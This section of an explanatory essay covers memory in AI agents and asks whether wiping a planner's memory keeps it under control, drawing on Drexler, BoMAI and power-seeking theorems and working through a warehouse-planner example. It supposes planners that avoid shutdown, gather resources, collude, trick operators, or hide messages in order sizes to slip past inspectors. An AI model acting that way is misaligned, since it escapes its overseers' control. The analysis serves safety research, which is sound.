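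Clearing the context also saves a lot of computation, because the computation then grows only roughly in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on a single H100 processor with Delethink, and 27 months with full context.

Unlike the agents with free bits, the language models didn't have to discover from scratch how to write and read. Aghajohari and colleagues found that models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters could already continue from the carried-over text before any training with Delethink, and kept most of their usual performance. A model with 120 billion parameters could also do this, on tasks that included programming and crossword puzzles. Training could therefore start from many successful examples, which an agent that writes random bits lacks.

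This also makes it harder to say how far the models learned to write notes for themselves. Four thousand tokens from the end of an ordinary chain of reasoning may well contain most of what the model needs to continue. The researchers also kept the first hundred tokens of the first chunk in every later prompt, because they might contain a plan. Equal performance shows that the carried-over text was sufficient, but not that the model wrote it to serve as notes.

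The question stays visible throughout, so a model that loses an intermediate result can work it out again. In this respect the task resembles planning in a fully observed environment, where memory only saves the planner from repeating calculations. A model faces a harder problem when it has to record information that it won't be able to see later. *MemAgent* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, in this case to train a language model to record what is relevant in a long text and ignore the rest. The model had a context of 8,000 tokens and trained on texts of about 60,000. It could then handle texts of up to 3.5 million tokens.

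Tests that removed parts of the method showed that reinforcement learning was critical to these results, so this model did have to learn what to write. The effect of memory size varied by task type. Models that succeed at reading long texts may still do poorly at acting over long periods. In the MemoryArena benchmark described earlier, agents with leading memory systems often failed at related tasks spread over several sessions.

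### Traces that nobody intended as memory

In all of these experiments, the designers supplied a place to write. Zhang and colleagues noticed that networks without one sometimes stored information in the robot's body instead. A network with no memory could hold the arm at slightly different angles, or move it at slightly different speeds, depending on what had happened earlier, and then react to these differences on later steps. The researchers compare this behavior to counting on one's fingers and say it partly inspired their method.

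They illustrate it with a task in which the arm had to put a plate or a bottle through a horizontal or vertical slot without being told which combination it faced. The network without memory managed three of the four combinations. But they point out that an agent can solve this task by reacting to collisions, and they didn't measure how much information the arm's posture carried. The observation is plausible, but this task isn't a controlled test of it.

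Martin and colleagues tested unintended memory more directly. Their theorem about artifacts, described earlier, suggests that an agent needs less internal memory if it can see traces of its past.

In the experiments, an agent had to find a fixed goal on a 13-by-13 grid, always from the same starting cell. Each cell had its own faint pattern of dots. The simplest agents learned one weight per visible pixel for each action, so an agent with 16 weights per action saw a 4-by-4 patch of pixels. The table gives the total reward, which is the number of times the agent reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

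| What the agent could see besides the dots | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| the shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| a random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

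An agent that could see the shortest path did more than three times as well with 16 weights per action as an agent without a path did with 64. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment substituted for up to 48 weights per action. But the designers drew this path, and it leads to a goal that the agent has not yet found, so it works more like a signpost than a memory. The designers also provided the random path and the landmarks, which helped too, at least for agents with 64 or more weights.

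The experiment also measured a different kind of memory from the one in the theorem. The theorem is about how many past observations an agent needs to keep, whereas the agent's weights store what it has learned about the grid as a whole (procedural memory, in the terms of the opening section). An agent that can tell the cells apart can reach a fixed goal without any record of past events, because it can learn the right direction for each cell. The paths made these directions easier to learn, but that doesn't show that a trace in the environment replaced a record of past events.

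Only the fading trail came from the agent's own behaviour. Martin and colleagues counted an agent as using the environment as memory if it did significantly better than an agent with more weights and no trail. The agent with the trail passed this test only at 256 weights, where it beat a 400-weight agent without one. That larger agent was easy to beat, since it did worse than the 256-weight agent without a trail. Between agents with 256 weights each, the trail adds 757 to the total, only about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers also tested many pairs of agents, so a single significant result is weak evidence. The landmarks helped about as much as the trail, which suggests that the trail may have worked mainly by making places easier to recognise.

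The agents with deep neural networks couldn't learn a good policy in the environment with the fading trail. They trained on stored experience from earlier in the run, and the trail had changed since then.

Even if the trail did work as memory, the agent did not choose to write it. The environment drew it wherever the agent went, and the agent only had to learn how to respond. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to make such traces for later use, for example by going out of their way to mark a junction. The cart with one bit came close to this in 1999. It learned to give up a step to change the bit, which affected only what it would see later, although its designers had provided both the bit and the action for changing it.

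## What does removing memory from an AI planner change?

An AI planner that starts afresh in every planning cycle can't recall a scheme it worked out in an earlier cycle, but it can still pursue a distant goal if it can see how much progress it has made. Some writers on AI safety see removing memory as one way to keep capable planners under control. Whether it makes a planner safer depends on what the planner can see, what it can change and what its goal is.

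### The case for fresh starts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI can be a large set of services, each performing tasks of limited scope and duration, rather than a single agent with lasting goals of its own. For example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a far more intelligent system could have the same narrow goal. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown wouldn't help it translate that sentence. Drexler adds that developers who want a service to be cheap and fast will tend to remove any planning that its task doesn't need.

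Digital memory is a distinct physical part of a computer, so developers can separate performing a task from learning across tasks. In Drexler's example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains new software on it, and can test that software before releasing it. The cars don't learn individually, so the software in each car can stay fixed between updates while the manufacturer's records keep growing.

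Removing memory may also make it harder for AI systems to collude. Suppose people ask several highly capable systems for advice and worry that the systems will cooperate to deceive them. Drexler suggests using fixed copies that keep no memory between problems, so that they make "history-blind, single-move decisions". A system that can't recall how the others behaved last time can't reward them for cooperating or punish them for refusing. Drexler also recommends using many different systems with opposing objectives, adding critics that can each expose a deceptive answer, and limiting what each system knows about its wider circumstances.

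Removing memory also makes a planner easier to test. A memoryless planner's behaviour depends only on its current input, so a tester who recreates that input can see how the planner will behave in use. A malicious instruction given one day does not affect the planner the next, unless it has left a trace in the planner's surroundings.

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applies similar ideas to language models. Planning models receive a goal as a prompt and propose several plans, other systems help to evaluate them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Drexler relies on bounded tasks, plans that people can read, and the separation of roles, and doesn't ask for the planners' memory to be removed. He notes that a single very capable model could fill all the roles. In a comment, a reader comes closer to proposing memoryless planners,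 suggesting that each system run in sessions of limited length and have its short-term variables cleared at the end of each session.

Drexler's 2019 report also lists conditions that make collusion easier, including similar systems with shared objectives and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Daily calls to the same planner can easily meet these conditions, even if the planner keeps no memory from one day to the next. If the copies all have the same goal and each can see the results of the last one's work, they will cooperate just by planning well, without making a deal. Drexler acknowledges a related danger that linked services could together start to behave like a single agent in ways nobody intended.

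### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that remembers everything and relies on other restrictions for safety. BoMAI is a theoretical algorithm that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and any remaining steps give zero reward.

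At step $j$ of episode $i$, when the episode has $m$ steps, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,k)} \;\middle|\; h\right],$$

where $r_{(i,k)}$ is the reward at step $k$ and $h$ is everything it has seen and done in this episode and all earlier ones. It therefore uses its whole history to predict rewards, but the sum stops at the end of the current episode.

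BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it tries to maximize. So power outside the room is useless to it, no matter how much it remembers or how well it understands the world.

This argument assumes that BoMAI has correct beliefs about its situation. But it has to learn a model of the world, and a wrong model can fit all its experience so far. For example, it might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

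To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalise models that need a lot of storage to predict what happens within an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more storage if it tracks the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually stops using the dangerous models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty increases. The guarantee doesn't cover BoMAI's early episodes, and the algorithm requires far more computation than any real computer could provide.

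Clearing BoMAI's memory between episodes would make it less safe. The proof depends on its model becoming accurate, and an agent that forgets each episode can't improve its model from one to the next.

### Why optimal planners tend to keep their options open

The main objection to relying on forgetting is that, as shown earlier, a perfect planner with the same objective and a sufficient view of the world continues where the last cycle stopped. If the best plan involves gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, each new planner will work towards that too.

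Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study when the best plan involves seeking power. They consider only stationary deterministic policies in finite MDPs where the reward depends only on the state, so none of the agents in their theorems has memory.

Suppose an agent at a junction can switch itself off permanently or enter a workshop. The workshop has three spots, A, B and C. The agent enters at A, and can then stay where it is or move to any other spot. We give each state a reward, including the off state, and ask how often switching off is the better choice.

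If a reward function makes switching off better, then being off forever gives more reward than staying at A forever. Suppose the rewards of "off" and A are swapped. Staying at A now gives what being off used to give, and being off gives less, so the agent should enter the workshop. Each reward function that favours switching off is therefore paired with one that favours the workshop, so switching off is better for at most half of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states. This holds for every discount factor.

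The swap works because the agent can stay in one place in the workshop, which is the only thing it can do when it is off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general condition. Two actions must lead to regions that the agent won't otherwise reach, and one region must contain a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger region is then optimal at least as often as the other action.

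If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, only where it ends up matters. When the four possible resting places have different rewards, "off" has the highest in 6 of the 24 ways to assign them, so the agent should enter the workshop in the other 18, or three quarters. For their own environment with four resting places, Turner and colleagues had proved only that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this bound to at least three quarters. The share can rise further with more resting places, and the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

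Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[v_R^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function and $v_R^*(s)$ is the optimal value of $s$ under it. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can't influence, and rescales the rest to a reward per step. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, and being at A has a power of 3/4, the expected maximum of three such rewards.

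The tendency depends on looking ahead. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent at the junction compares only the rewards for being off and for being at A, and each is higher in half of the assignments. Turner and colleagues likewise find no tendency at $\gamma = 0$ in their example when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. None of these agents has a memory, so the difference comes from how far ahead they look.

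The theorems count the ways to assign rewards to states, not how likely a designer is to choose each one. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and most of the counted assignments don't resemble any task that anyone would set. The theorems also assume that rewards depend only on the state. If rewards can depend on actions too, a designer can make any single memoryless policy optimal, including one that switches off on request.

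The conditions can also be hard to meet. For discount factors below 1, the environment needs exact symmetries, and irregular randomness can break them even for long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

Applying these results to trained systems is a further step. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform every human, and that most real tasks are partially observable. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the theory and extends it to learned policies. The theorems show that optimal planners don't need memory to have tendencies to avoid shutdown, but they don't establish how strong such tendencies are in a particular trained model.

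### A warehouse planner with six things to lose

Suppose a company calls a planner afresh each morning to keep a warehouse stocked. The warehouse sells 10 crates a day. A crate costs £6 when the planner orders it and sells for £10, so a normal day brings a profit of £40. An order arrives three mornings later, before the warehouse opens. The planner sees the current stock and the pending orders, and orders enough to bring their total up to 40 crates, which covers today and the next three days.

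On a normal morning there are 10 crates in stock and 20 on order, so the planner orders 10. It can do this for years without remembering any past orders. The table shows what happens if the company removes one thing at a time and keeps the rest.

| What the company removes | What this stops | What remains | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation history | acting later on remarks that nobody wrote down | daily ordering | £40 for a missed warning |
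| the planner's notes | using facts recorded only in the notes | daily ordering | up to about £4 a day |
| the view of pending orders | allowing for crates already on the way | ordering by stock alone | stock of up to 70 crates instead of 10 |
| the standing objective | ordering without a request | work on request | £40 for each forgotten request |
| the long horizon | investments that pay off slowly | daily ordering, if the horizon is at least four days | £5 a day from one missed contract |
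| the persistence of the world | any lasting effect | proposals | £40 a day, unless someone else places the orders |

**Conversation history.** Suppose the manager mentions on Monday that the ordering system will be down on Thursday. A planner that remembers this can order 20 crates on Wednesday. If it forgets, it will try to order on Thursday and fail, so nothing will arrive on Sunday and the warehouse will lose a day's sales.

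The planner could act on the warning before it forgets, by ordering 20 crates on Monday. But on Tuesday, a fresh planner would see 40 crates in stock or on order, 10 more than usual, and order nothing. It would undo Monday's precaution because it couldn't tell why the extra crates were there. Recording the warning in a calendar that the planner reads each morning would solve the problem.

**Notes.** Suppose two suppliers charge the same prices, but one of them fails to deliver one order in five and refunds the money. The planner doesn't know which one it is. The ordering system reports a failed delivery only on the morning the order was due.

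A planner with notes can choose a supplier at random, write down any failure and switch to the other supplier for good. If its first choice was the unreliable one, it loses one delivery before it switches, and an average of 0.4 more from the two orders it has already placed. Since it starts with the unreliable supplier half the time, the expected loss is 0.7 days of sales, or £28 in total. A planner without notes that chooses at random every morning loses about 10% of its deliveries, or £4 a day, for as long as it runs.

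However, the planner doesn't need notes if it can see which supplier has each pending order. It can follow the rule "use the supplier of the most recent pending order, unless that supplier failed to deliver this morning". After a failure it switches suppliers, and the new entry in the order book shows the next morning's planner which supplier to use, as the notes did. With this memoryless rule, the planner loses £28, the same as it does with notes.

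If the planner can't see what it has already ordered but still orders enough to bring the visible stock up to 40, it sees 10 crates and orders 30. It does the same on the next two mornings because none of the new crates have arrived yet. The stock then climbs to 70, falls back, and settles into an 11-day cycle between 10 and 70 crates, with an average of about 37. Memory of the last two orders would prevent this cycle.

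A planner designed to work without memory could order 10 crates every morning without checking anything. This would work perfectly until sales changed. The planner then couldn't reliably correct its orders, because it couldn't tell whether a shortage was already being fixed.

Removing memory also removes the planner's standing objective, so it has no reason to prefer a full warehouse to an empty one. The manager has to ask for an order each morning, and if the manager forgets once, the company loses a day's sales three days later. The benefit is that the planner stops working when the requests stop. But a company could easily restore the objective by accident, for example by leaving a line in the order book that gives the target stock as 40 crates.

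The planner needs a long enough horizon to keep the warehouse stocked. If it counts only three days, including today, it orders nothing, because an order costs money now and the crates arrive too late to count. The warehouse is then empty after three days. With a four-day horizon, today's order pays for itself by the fourth day, so the planner orders 10 crates every morning and keeps the warehouse stocked indefinitely.

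Suppose a supplier offers an exclusive contract that shuts out other buyers. It costs £300 and raises profit by £5 a day. A planner with a one-year horizon would sign it even if it remembered nothing, because it would gain £1,525 after the fee, so erasing the planner's memory doesn't prevent this kind of resource gathering. Shortening its horizon to four days does, because it would then expect only £20 in return for its £300 and would refuse.

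Horizon also affects how the planner values its own next call. With a one-year horizon, each morning without a planner costs £40 if nobody else places the order. If the planner could schedule its own calls, it would have a reason to do so, even though it keeps no memory from one day to the next. With a four-day horizon, it has no such reason, because tomorrow's order will arrive on the fifth day. It would count a suspension as a saving, since tomorrow's order costs £60 within the horizon and earns nothing until afterwards. A short horizon can therefore create a new problem by giving today's planner a reason to block tomorrow's.

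A company can keep a planner's actions from lasting by having it work on a copy of the ordering system that is reset every night. The planner then can't build anything up from one day to the next, but it also can't stock the warehouse. To get orders placed, the company can have a person review each proposal and place the real order, so that the planner's actions last only if that person approves them. If the person approves everything without reading it, the planner's actions last just as they did without the reset.

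### When forgetting limits a planner

The planner could do without its notes because its ordinary actions left a record in the order book, which it could still read. For removing memory to have much effect, an operator would also have to control what the planner can see of such records. If we remove the notes and also hide the suppliers' names, the planner can't tell a good supplier from a bad one, however many deliveries fail.

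Forgetting therefore limits a planner that sees little of the state and can't leave lasting records. It also limits one that must learn about an unknown environment, unless the evidence is visible in the environment. These limits apply to harmful plans as well as useful ones. For example, a planner that forgot each day's result and had no record to consult couldn't find out which of its overseers checks the orders carelessly if that took several weeks.

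Blocking all records is difficult when the planner does useful work. If each order has a free-text field, the planner can write itself any message. Without one, it can still encode information in the order sizes. Two pending orders of 0 to 40 crates each have $41^2 = 1681$ possible combinations, enough for 10 bits, although most would leave the warehouse badly stocked. An inspector who compared the orders with sales would probably notice.

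The planner would also need a convention for reading such a code. Fresh copies of the same planner could share one because they have the same weights and instructions, but the learning experiments with memory bits suggest that agents don't find such conventions easily. Continuity is more likely to come from plain traces such as the order book. Orders help the next planner because their meaning is obvious, and the company can't hide them without making the planner worse at its job.

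In the warehouse, cutting the planner's horizon from a year to four days stops it from signing the contract but leaves daily ordering intact. Hiding the pending orders disrupts daily ordering and doesn't stop a planner with a long horizon from signing the contract. A company worried about resource gathering should therefore start by limiting the planner's horizon and its authority to sign contracts. If the company is worried that one day's malicious instruction might influence the next day's plan, clearing the conversation and the notes is a better remedy, provided that the planner couldn't copy the instruction anywhere else.

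### How language-model planners differ

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*, which looks back at his earlier report, Drexler judged that his general model of AI development fitted language models quite well, even though the technology was very different from anything he had expected. An MDP with an optimal planner fits language models less well.

Language-model planners aren't optimal, so we can't assume that each cycle will continue the last one's plan. A fresh call may choose a different approach, or undo a sensible step because it can't see the reason for it, as the warehouse planner did on Tuesday. A written plan can keep a fallible planner on a task that it would otherwise keep restarting, so forgetting is a stronger restriction than the theory suggests. It also does more harm, because it disrupts legitimate long tasks in the same way.

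A language model's goals also vary with the prompt, so it may act on somewhat different goals when an operator rewords a request. It may also infer a goal from what it reads. If the warehouse planner finds a half-finished supplier negotiation in its inbox, it may continue it even though nobody has asked it to that morning. Deleting the standing objective may therefore not remove the goal if yesterday's unfinished work is still in view.

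A language model sees only the text in its context and whatever it can look up with its tools, which is usually a small part of the state. Memory therefore helps it more than it helps an agent in a fully observed MDP. The earlier results fit this pattern. In Delethink, models coped well when the question stayed in their context, and in MemoryArena, agents often failed when later tasks depended on earlier sessions. These results are about performance, so they don't show whether removing an agent's notes makes it less likely to pursue a harmful plan.

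Tools also make memory harder to remove, because an agent that can search files, read messages and write to shared folders has many places to keep a record. Suppose an operator runs several agents separately but lets them all use one message board. Clearing their contexts doesn't delete their posts, and a new agent can read those posts as easily as the agent that wrote them.
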